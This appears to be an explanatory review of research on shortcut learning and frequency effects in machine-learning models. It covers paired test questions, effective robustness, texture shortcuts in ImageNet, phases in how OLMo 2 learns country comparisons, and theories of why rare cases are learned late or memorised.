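On the copying problem, the chain-of-thought model scored 100% in-distribution and 7.0% after the change. Its shortcut rate was 92.7%, so most of its errors were the ones copying would produce. Across six such constructions, the shortcut rate ranged from 69.7% to 99.3%. The recursive model, which had no access to the planted signals, scored between 86.0% and 99.7% on the same tests. The robot test described earlier uses the same idea by swapping cues.

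A shortcut rate needs a baseline, because a model that picks one of ten digits at random will match the shortcut about 10% of the time. The measure is most useful when there are many possible answers. On yes-or-no questions where the shortcut is always wrong, every error matches the shortcut, so the rate is just 100% minus the accuracy.

### Altered versions of familiar problems

Evaluators usually can't plant a correlation in the training data of a large commercial model, but they can make a small change to a question that reverses the correct answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that spread on social media in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

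Asking more questions with an unstated constraint like this can reveal the shortcut "walk if it is near", which gives the wrong answer to them. These questions don't reveal the shortcut "choose the more cautious option", because a model that always recommends driving would answer them all correctly. A model may also have memorised the answer to the famous question. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card exposes both problems, because walking is then the better choice.

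The researchers wrote 100 pairs of this kind, called CORE-100, and had people check which action was best in each version. The edits are tiny; one pair differs only in whether an object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. The researchers tested ten models as they stood in July 2026 and calculated each model's selectivity, which is how much more often it chose the action suited to the constraint when the constraint applied than when it did not. The table shows the results for four of the models and for the people who checked the questions.

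| | Chose the constrained action when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint was absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the first kind of question but came fourth when both versions counted. All ten models scored 4.3 to 11.1 points higher on the first kind alone than on average over both. The original failure also remained. When an object had to be at the destination, as with the car, the models chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other types of constraint. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.

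Paired questions also change how we judge attempted fixes. One such fix was to prompt the model to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed when the constraint applied, but it chose the constrained action 31 points more often when the constraint was absent. Grading can introduce a similar error. When the researchers told an automatic judge about the constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions.

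For seven open-weight models, the researchers could also measure how strongly each model preferred walking to driving. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference when the car has to be there, but in every model the preference for walking fell as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Six of the seven recommended walking at short distances. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving, but its preference also varied with distance. It seems to have been right because it favoured driving in general.

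Other tests alter familiar problems without changing the answer. Several, including *GSM-Symbolic*, add irrelevant text to self-contained problems. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model responds to details that should not matter, though the added length could also contribute. In CORE-100, adding an irrelevant clause about as long as a helpful one changed the results by at most 2.3 points. The earlier comparison of cipher shifts of 13 and 12 also altered the task, but it replaced a common version with a rare one, so it measured the effect of frequency as well.

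### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

A model may lose accuracy on a shifted test set because the new inputs are harder for every model. Comparing it with other models helps separate this general loss from one specific to that model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its in-distribution accuracy. On many pairs of test sets, the models lay close to a straight line. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line but not away from it.

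The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. For ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, the line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the transformed scale.

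Effective robustness is a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, the line predicts 78.3% accuracy on the shifted set for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, and 91.6% for one with 97%.

| Model | In-distribution | Shifted | Shift gap | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78.3% | 11.7 points | 78.3% | 0 |
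| B | 90% | 84.0% | 6.0 points | 78.3% | +5.7 points |
| C | 97% | 88.0% | 9.0 points | 91.6% | −3.6 points |

Model C has a smaller shift gap than model A, but it does worse on the shifted set than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Part of its in-distribution score may have come from a shortcut that failed there, so a test that targets a specific cue would be worthwhile.

For some shifts, there is no clear linear relationship between models' accuracy on in-distribution test sets and their accuracy on shifted ones. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the models may have relied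 on these differences to varying degrees. Similarity between images from the same hospital may also explain some of the spread.

An effective robustness of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the line describes how other models perform, not how a model with the intended rule would perform. If every model used to fit the line relies on the same shortcut, the predicted accuracy already includes the loss from that shortcut. The method is also hard to apply to current language models, because evaluators seldom know the training data well enough to draw an in-distribution test set from it.

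### Shifted sets that keep the shortcut

A shifted test set can't expose a shortcut that still works on it. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) studied frequency shortcuts. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, or how finely a pattern repeats across an image, not how often an input occurs in the training data. Most of these shortcuts correspond to textures.

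To find them, the researchers searched for a small set of spatial frequencies, about 5% of the total, that was enough for a model to recognise a class. They filtered out everything else and tested the model on what remained. If it still recognised more than a chosen share of the images, they counted the class as having a shortcut. They then compared these classes with the others on several test sets.

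| Test set | What changes | Classes with a shortcut compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected in the same way | Better |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and weather effects | Better |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Hand-drawn sketches | About the same |
| ImageNet-R | Cartoons, paintings and toys | Worse |

Texture shortcuts keep working on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C, which largely preserve texture, but stop working on the cartoons and paintings of ImageNet-R. Classes with a shortcut did worse than the others on ImageNet-R, and being easier to recognise wouldn't explain this. The close fit between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy is no evidence that models avoid texture shortcuts, because the shortcuts work on both. Wang and colleagues treat ImageNet-V2 as in-distribution, while Miller and colleagues treat it as shifted.

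Such a test set can even favour the model that relies more on shortcuts. In the study, CCT and ResNet50 had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (80.6% and 80.1%). CCT had shortcuts for more classes, yet it scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, while ResNet50 scored 48.9%. The researchers suggest that CCT had also learned other features, so its shortcuts did not hurt its performance.

Whether all of these patterns are shortcuts also depends on the rule the model was meant to learn. The strongest case was the class "window screen", which ResNet18 recognised in 66% of the full images and 94% of the filtered ones. A window screen is a fine mesh, so its texture is arguably the right evidence.

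## When is a frequency gap evidence of a shortcut?

A frequency gap by itself is weak evidence of a shortcut, because other problems can also make a model less accurate on rare inputs. It becomes strong evidence when a specific suspected shortcut predicts which inputs the model will get wrong and what it will answer instead.

### Rival explanations

There are at least four alternatives to a shortcut. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation.

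| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Errors cluster on inputs where the suspected rule is wrong, and the model gives that rule's answer |
| Missing fact | The gap closes when the evaluator puts the fact in the prompt |
| Memorised answers | The model does well on common questions and badly on equally easy variants of them |
| Harder or more fragmented inputs | The gap shrinks when frequent and rare inputs have the same difficulty and number of tokens |
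| Wrong labels on rare items | The gap shrinks when people check and correct the labels |

A fact can seem to be missing when the model has stored it but can't recall it. In models trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. If thinking closes much of the gap, the model had probably stored the facts. But thinking can also steer a model away from a shortcut, so this result doesn't rule one out.

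Memorisation may help on common inputs and hurt on rare ones. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored how much models relied on memorisation in their reasoning. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones on ordinary problems (0.392 against 0.356), but a lower one on long-tail problems (0.443 against 0.468). These differences are small, and they don't show that memorisation caused the errors.

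Splitting rare words into several tokens may also hurt accuracy. One tokenizer splits "Ostriches" into four. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally did better on inputs where every word was a single token. Rare words also tend to be less familiar, so this comparison alone can't show that the splitting caused the difference.

A wrong label can make an input look difficult, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the ImageNet test photographs on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong. Among the 1,833 on which human annotators could reach a verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the test photographs. Only 11% of the 1,833 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the models recognised.

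Guo selected photographs by failure rather than rarity, but rare classes can also have many wrong labels. According to *Bugs in the Data* (2022), nearly all the photographs in ImageNet's class for one uncommon ferret species show domestic ferrets. In the class "kit fox", 92% show young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also the word for a young fox. If a model correctly identified 95% of both common and rare animals, but 2% of the common labels and 20% of the rare ones were wrong, its measured accuracy would be about 93% on common animals and 76% on rare ones, a 17-point gap caused entirely by the labels.

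Extra training data can help separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data in which a fifth of the pictures were atypical and another fifth had random labels. The classifiers gave similarly low probabilities to the labels of both kinds. When the researchers added flipped and cropped copies of the pictures, the probabilities rose much more for the atypical ones. Feldman points out that a single sample from a rare group looks the same as an outlier, so one example is not enough to make this distinction.

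### Crossing frequency with the suspected shortcut

An evaluator who suspects a particular shortcut can check for it most directly by sorting the test inputs by frequency and by whether the shortcut gives the right answer. Suppose two models identify birds in photographs. The evaluator sorts the photographs by how common the species is in the training data and by whether the background matches the bird, with equal numbers in all four groups.

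| | Frequent, consistent | Frequent, conflicting | Rare, consistent | Rare, conflicting | Frequency gap | Conflict gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 94% | 65% | 64% | 30 points | 1 point |
| Model B | 96% | 50% | 94% | 48% | 2 points | 46 points |

Model A averages 94.5% on common species and 64.5% on rare ones, a frequency gap of 30 percentage points. The background makes almost no difference to its accuracy, so the evaluator should look for missing knowledge, harder photographs or wrong labels. Model B relies heavily on the background for both common and rare species, but an evaluator who looked only at the frequency gap would suspect Model A of using the shortcut instead.

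The result changes if backgrounds match in 90% of the photographs of common species but only half of those of rare species. Model B then scores 91.4% on common species and 71% on rare ones, a frequency gap of about 20 points that comes almost entirely from the shortcut. Real data can easily have this kind of imbalance, since exceptions to a correlation may be concentrated among rare inputs.

A model can also use a shortcut as a fallback when it lacks knowledge. Suppose Model C scores 95% on consistent photographs and 93% on conflicting ones for common species, but 90% and 40% for rare species. Its frequency gap is 29 points, almost the same as Model A's. But its conflict gap is 2 points for common species and 50 for rare ones, which suggests that it relies on the background when it doesn't recognise the bird. Missing knowledge and a shortcut would then both contribute to the frequency gap,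 and the evaluator needs all four accuracies to see this.

### France or Brazil?

The country comparisons by Chan and colleagues also show when such rules appear during training. Asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model can answer in at least three ways:

- Frequency: it chooses the country it has seen more often. This is France, with 211.5 million mentions in OLMo 2's training data against Brazil's 67.3 million.
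- Position: it chooses the country in a particular place in the question, either first or last.
- Value: it compares the areas, about 0.55 million and 8.51 million square kilometres, and chooses Brazil.

The frequency rule fails here, but it often works because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. The correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62.

To work out which rule a model was using, the researchers fitted the logistic regression mentioned earlier at many points in training. In simplified form:

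ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(n₁/n₂) + c × ln(v₁/v₂)

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the country named first, n₁ and n₂ are the number of times it has seen each country so far, and v₁ and v₂ are the areas. The term a measures the preference for a position, because it is the only term left when the counts and areas are equal. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so a preference for particular countries would not look like a preference for a position.

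They then calculated the *drop-one accuracy* of each feature:

Drop-one accuracy = accuracy of the regression with all three features − its accuracy without one of them

"Accuracy" here means how often the regression predicts the model's choice, whether or not that choice is right. If the regression predicts 85% of the choices with all three features and 70% without the counts, the drop-one accuracy of frequency is 15 points. The feature with the largest drop is the dominant one at that point in training. A small drop doesn't prove that a feature has no influence, because correlated features can stand in for each other. Without the counts, for example, the areas still carry some of the same information.

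### Three phases of learning

The researchers first varied the share of generated comparison sentences in the training data of their 163-million-parameter models. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models chose mainly by frequency, then by position, and finally by the true areas. The table shows the results for each share over about 7,560 training steps.

| Share of comparison sentences | Frequency rule | Position rule | True areas |
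|---|---|---|---|
| None | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end of training | Never learned |
| 0.01% | Same | Lasts to the end of training | Never learned |
| 0.1% | Same | Brief | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | Absent | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was nearly identical in all four cases. More training on the task did not prevent the model from starting with the frequency rule, but it did determine whether the model later learned the right one.

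The models might have memorised the comparisons, since the test used the same countries as the training sentences. To check, the researchers trained another model on data with 1% comparison sentences and left out 4,644 of the 23,220 country pairs. The countries' true areas became about as important for predicting the model's choices on the left-out pairs as on the others. The model had therefore learned something that worked for new pairs, although it had seen each country in other comparisons.

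### From a Zipfian to a uniform distribution

If the frequency rule comes from unequal exposure, the phase should weaken when all countries appear equally often. Chan and colleagues tested this by selecting ordinary text that mentioned countries roughly equally often and, separately, by making the generated sentences cover all countries equally. When they did both, the most mentioned country appeared only 11 times as often as the least mentioned, instead of 6,800 times.

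The early frequency phase was strong when the ordinary text was Zipfian, whichever kind of generated sentences the model saw, and much weaker when the ordinary text was uniform. When the generated sentences were uniform too, the phase nearly vanished and the models learned to use the true areas earliest. An earlier abstract by Chan and colleagues, based on slightly smaller models, made the slightly stronger claim that the phase disappeared under a uniform distribution.

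Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation in a finished model. But selecting texts by the countries they mention also changes the mix of topics, which the researchers did not control for. For example, a uniform selection might include less about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar.

### The results for OLMo 2

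The researchers examined checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to find out whether the phases also occur without generated sentences. The table shows the models' accuracy at comparing countries by area at the last checkpoint of the first stage of pretraining. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What happened after the early frequency phase | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
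| OLMo 2 1B | A long position phase, with no switch to the true areas | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | A long position phase, with no switch to the true areas | 64.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | A position phase, then the true areas from about 1 trillion tokens | 74.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | A position phase, then the true areas from about 400 billion tokens | 84.5% |

The researchers also tested the 32B model on nine comparisons, including people's birth years and films' box office takings. Each comparison had two versions, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. At the first available checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the dominant feature in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more frequent name usually gives the wrong answer. This pattern would result from a habit of choosing familiar names, not from partial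 knowledge of the right answers.

Not every comparison showed all the phases, but those that appeared mostly kept the same order. The OLMo 2 results are observational, because the researchers did not change these models' training data. Still, the results suggest that the phases in the small models were not just a product of the generated sentences.

### Why a frequency split can miss the position rule

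Suppose a model always chooses the country named second. If every pair appears in both orders, it gets exactly half the answers right for both famous and obscure countries. Its frequency gap is zero even though it never compares the countries. This shortcut depends on the order of the names in the question, so counting names in the training data can't reveal it.

Reversing the order can show whether a model is sticking to one position. The table gives how often OLMo 2 32B kept or changed its answer when Chan and colleagues did this. The last column follows from the others, because a model that sticks to one position is right in one of the two orders.

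| Comparison and tokens seen | Chose the first name both times | Chose the second name both times | Right both times | Wrong both times | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, 84 billion | 0.1% | 72.5% | 19.5% | 7.9% | 55.8% |
| University founding year, 1 trillion | 0.9% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Country area, 5 trillion | 8.2% | 4.6% | 78.1% | 9.1% | 84.5% |

The model followed the position rule on almost three-quarters of the birth-year pairs, although its accuracy looks like a little knowledge plus a lot of guessing. Its accuracy on founding years was similar, but there it chose the wrong university in both orders on 30.4% of the pairs. The question asked which university was newer, and older universities are often better known, so a preference for famous names might be part of the reason.

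A simple frequency split can miss a model that relies on frequency itself. For example, a model that always picks the more familiar of two country names may do equally well on pairs of famous countries and pairs of obscure ones, because its choice depends only on which name in the pair is more common. The evaluator should instead compare pairs in which the right answer is the more frequent name with pairs in which it is the less frequent one. The difference in performance is a conflict gap, with familiarity as the suspected cue. In the small models trained on Zipfian data, such a gap narrowed during training but was still there near the end.

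### When the model knows the answer but takes the shortcut

A wrong comparison could still mean that the model doesn't know the two values. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested this by asking ten models for the values as well as the comparison, such as the lengths of two rivers and which was longer. The models would have been right more often if they had compared their own figures, so missing facts can't fully explain their errors.

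The researchers then built a balanced test with 16 groups of equal size. The groups covered every combination of four factors: whether the right answer was the more popular item, whether it came first, whether the model's own figures supported it, and whether its name was closely associated with words like "longest". This prevents one cue from getting the credit for another. They measured the effect of a cue with a *risk ratio*:

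Risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. In the bird example, the background has a ratio of about 1.9 for Model B (95% divided by 49%). Lehmann and colleagues found ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity. Order had the largest effect in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio for the models' own figures rose to around 1.5 in the largest models.

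The largest models, with up to 32 billion parameters, tended to follow their own figures when these were accurate and far apart, and surface cues otherwise. This resembles Model C, which uses a shortcut mainly where its knowledge is poor. Thinking before answering raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points, but their comparisons still sometimes contradicted their figures. In some cases, the model seemed to produce an answer first and then numbers to support it.

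### Does a gap show a failure to reason?

Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that has learned to reason should not do significantly worse on problems with less frequent terms. Multiplication works the same way for 23 as for 24, so a large accuracy gap between them suggests that the model isn't applying a general method reliably. But a model can learn a general rule and still fail on a rare input because it misidentifies something the rule depends on.

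Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, found evidence of this in BERT. They studied the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb, as in "the section adds", and considered three possibilities:

- BERT follows the rule perfectly, in which case word frequency should make no difference.
- It remembers which nouns and verbs occur together, in which case it should fail on new combinations.
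- It follows the rule but sometimes misjudges whether a word is singular or plural, in which case it should make more mistakes on rare words.

On grammatical but meaningless sentences, BERT had an error rate of 17.6% for combinations it had never seen and 15.6% for those it had. A model that only remembered combinations would have got about half of the new ones wrong. New versions of BERT, trained on data in which 60 chosen verbs appeared between once and 10,000 times in each form, made fewer mistakes on the verbs they had seen more often.

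To find out why, they trained small classifiers to predict from BERT's internal values whether a subject or verb was singular or plural. The classifiers' combined error rate was close to BERT's own error rate on the agreement task, and it fell similarly as verbs became more frequent. This fits the third possibility. The gap arose mainly because BERT had not learned whether the rare verbs were singular or plural, and a model with that problem may still have learned the agreement rule.

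In another experiment, by contrast, the researchers made one form of a verb much more common than the other, and BERT tended to choose the common form even where it was wrong. The classifier could identify the rarer form just as well as before, so missing information didn't explain these errors. BERT seems to have used something like a shortcut, "choose the more common form", though the experiment couldn't show whether this overrode the rule or BERT lacked the rule for those verbs. One model can therefore have frequency gaps from both missing information and shortcuts. White and Arase also caution against attributing frequency effects in newer models solely to a loss of grammatical knowledge.

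Ciphers provide a second reply to the argument. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode words one letter at a time, with every shift from 1 to 25. Each word had seven letters and two tokens, so differences in how the answers were tokenized could not explain the results.

A model can move either way through the alphabet, so the number of steps needed is the smaller of the shift and 26 minus the shift. A shift of 25, for example, takes only one step forward. Accuracy generally fell as the shift increased, then rose again between 20 and 25. We would expect this pattern from a model that works through the steps and sometimes makes mistakes. Memorising common ciphers alone would not explain why accuracy rose as the number of steps fell.

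But accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most steps and is by far the most common shift in internet text. Difficulty can't explain this jump, so it is good evidence of memorisation. Accuracy also depended on the answer's probability, with GPT-4 scoring from 26% for unlikely letter sequences to 70% for common words. The models therefore showed signs of memorisation, a preference for likely text, and genuine but unreliable reasoning.

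*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models were more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. This is only a partial parallel to a frequency gap, because believability is not the same as frequency. McCoy and colleagues predict that in tasks with fixed rules, such as forming acronyms, the likelihood of the text affects people less than it affects language models, but they did not measure this.

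The 77.6-point gap in multiplication is good evidence that GPT-J-6B was more reliable with some numbers than others, but it doesn't show why. Examining the wrong answers could help explain it. If they were usually more common numbers than the right answers, even among problems of equal difficulty, that would suggest a shortcut like BERT's preference for the more common verb form.

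## Why do models learn rare cases last?

Training lowers a model's average error, and a rare case contributes little to that average. A model with limited capacity therefore reduces its error more by improving on common cases, even when the rare ones are no harder. As a result, a model can perform worse on rare cases than on common ones without using a shortcut. In the country comparisons, for example, small models learned to use the true areas only when comparison sentences made up enough of the training data.

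### Which features a small model keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied simple networks that learn several tasks at once. Each task depends on one or more features, patterns in the input that help to predict the answer. A network of width N has N neurons in its middle layer and can keep N features. The paper proves that the average error is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

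Utility = frequency of the task × error on that task that the feature removes

Suppose 90% of the training examples come from a common task with two features, and 10% come from a rare task with one.

| Feature | Task frequency | Error removed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first feature | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Common task, second feature | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Rare task, only feature | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

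A network of width two learns both features of the common task and nothing about the rare one, which gives it an average error of 0.1. Replacing the common task's second feature with the rare task's only feature would raise the average error to 0.225. A network of width three learns both tasks. The rare task is simpler because it needs only one feature, and a network of width one could learn it if it were the only task. The width-two network would also learn the rare task if it made up more than 20% of the examples, because the rare task's feature would then have a higher utility than the common task's second feature.

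Complexity matters as well as frequency. If a task depends on many features that each reduce the error slightly, each feature has low utility, and a small network may drop most of them. Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks, and the error on each task closely matched the prediction. Training the narrow networks for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help them learn the tasks they had dropped.

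The tasks in these experiments share no features. In real data, a rare task can often reuse what a model has learned from common ones, which may be one reason the gaps in grammar are so small.

A model can also learn some cases late because they are difficult, even if they are not rare. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) trained models on a synthetic task with ten equally frequent levels of difficulty. The models mastered the easiest levels early and improved on the hardest only later.

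### How common tasks erase rare ones

Even a network with some room for a rare task can fail to learn it, because updates from common tasks undo what it has learned. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron's direction is an angle, where 0° suits the common task and 90° suits the rare one. An example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards 90°, and each example of the common task turns it back. While the angle is small, the part that remains after G common updates is approximately:

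Angle remaining / angle at the start ≈ e^(−2ηG)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If η is 0.01, 82% of the angle remains after 10 common updates, 14% after 100 and almost nothing after 500. The network then has to start again when the next rare example arrives. With two neurons, each can specialise in one task.

More width also weakens the updates from common tasks. These updates depend on the error that remains on those tasks:

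Size of the common-task update ≤ 2√(λδ)

δ is the remaining error on the common tasks, weighted by their frequency, and λ is the highest utility among their features. If δ falls to a hundredth of its value, the upper limit on the update falls to a tenth. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, and after that they hardly disturb anything else.

To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied many examples of it in one batch, so its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches but forgot it before the next one, while wider networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next.

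### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added two invented tasks. They chose 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. For example, "pony" in "address analyze pony" means it is. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half for testing, so a model could not pass by memorising the training pairs.

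The tasks appeared from roughly a thousand times per batch down to once every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer versions much better. Only the larger models learned the addition rule, and they did so at the higher frequencies. When the comparison task appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes improved on it at the same rate relative to their progress on ordinary text. At one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. So when a task is rare enough, model size seems to affect more than the speed of learning.

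The spacing of examples also mattered. Models learned less from 100 examples in every 100th batch than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same. Forgetting between batches can explain this difference, but frequency alone can't.

The evidence on interference inside the models is less direct. The researchers measured how closely the updates from ordinary text lined up with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. An average above zero would help the task slightly, so the swings are better evidence of interference. The researchers measured only selected neurons in the first layer. They did not test larger models or ones trained for much longer, so their results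 don't show how rare a task must be before a frontier model fails to learn it.

### When memorising a rare example helps

If a model sees a rare case only once, it may have to memorise it. Feldman defines how much a model memorises the label of a training example as:

Memorisation = P(correct if trained with the example) − P(correct if trained without it)

Suppose a model labels an unusual photograph of a bird correctly 98% of the time if the photograph was in its training data, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.88. A typical photograph scores close to zero, because the model can label it correctly after training on similar ones.

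Feldman argues that a learner needs to memorise some labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. An unusual photograph in the training set may be an outlier that will never recur, and then memorising its label doesn't help. Or it may come from a small group that makes up about one in n of all photographs, where n is the size of the training set. New data will probably include more photographs from such a group, and the memorised label will help classify them. The learner can't distinguish these cases from one example, so it has to memorise both.

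When the tail is heavy, errors on these small groups add up. In Feldman's sample of 50,000 items, failing to fit an item that is the only one of its kind adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the learner's expected error. Such items make up about 17% of the sample, so a learner that fits them poorly loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, because some kinds never appear in training.

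Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Retraining a model without each example would take far too long, so for ImageNet they trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets and compared the models trained with each example to those trained without it. About 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The memorised examples were therefore at least as useful as ordinary ones, even though they included mislabelled pictures.

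The theory also predicts that memorising a single example helps a model classify particular new images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 2.9% of the test images, most of which depended on one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

Memorised examples can also support a general rule. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add three handwritten digits, and included some unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately could give the right total for new combinations of two such characters. Networks did much worse if they processed all three images together, or if strong weight decay, which pushes the weights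 towards zero, had kept them from memorising.

Memorisation can therefore be useful, but only if it carries over to similar inputs. In the Waterbirds experiment, the ordinary model fitted every exception in its training data but still did badly on new images from its worst group. Memorising a wrong label can also do harm when the example belongs to a common group, because the model could have inferred the right label from the group's other examples. An evaluator can check whether memorisation has helped by testing the model on new examples of the same rare kind.

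### When more shortcut-consistent data help

Balancing the data, the obvious remedy when exceptions to a shortcut are rare, made things worse in one case reported in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026). Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended rule is to output whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is to output whether the largest number is.

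Each training set had 16,384 lists, and the shortcut gave the right answer on 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The adversarial test set had 2,048 lists, and the shortcut was wrong on every one. A run counted as a success if the model got all 2,048 right at any check during training. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded. An attention head is a part of the network that selects which numbers to use.

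| Model | 50% consistent | 70% consistent | 90% consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

More shortcut-consistent data hurt the one-layer models and helped the two-layer ones. With 90% shortcut-consistent data, the two-layer models first learned the shortcut and got nearly all the adversarial lists wrong, but many later learned the intended rule. At the end, they still averaged about 99% accuracy on shortcut-consistent lists, so they had not simply reversed the shortcut.

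Chou and Hoang attribute this to *shortcut saturation*. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it makes almost no errors on consistent examples, so they produce only weak updates. Conflicting examples still produce strong updates, which can push a model with enough capacity towards the intended rule. In the two-layer, two-head models, the average update from conflicting examples was 16.8 times as large as that from consistent examples at the end of training on the 90% data.

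However, the ratio was also 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head models, which never learned the rule. Consistent examples were nine times as numerous as exceptions, and the two kinds pushed the model in almost exactly opposite directions, so their total effects nearly cancelled out. We would expect a ratio of about nine in a model that is stuck. Strong updates from the exceptions are therefore not enough to make a model learn the rule, and the researchers say their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

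Another possible reason is that this shortcut teaches part of the intended rule. To follow the shortcut, a model must learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, which it also needs to do for the sum. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information, so it doesn't give the model this intermediate step. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) similarly suggests that uneven data can help because they give a model an order in which to learn. If the shortcut helps by teaching part of the rule, one that has nothing in common with the intended rule, such as a hospital's metal token in an X-ray, might not help.

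The result also depends on the task and the measure:

- With three possible answers and a shortcut based on the first number, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in 90% of runs when the shortcut was right half the time and 93% when it was right only 15% of the time. They never succeeded at 33%, the level of chance.
- With three answers and a shortcut based on the largest number, a one-layer model did best, with 50% success against at most 27% for any two-layer model.
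- With numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in all ten runs even on balanced data.
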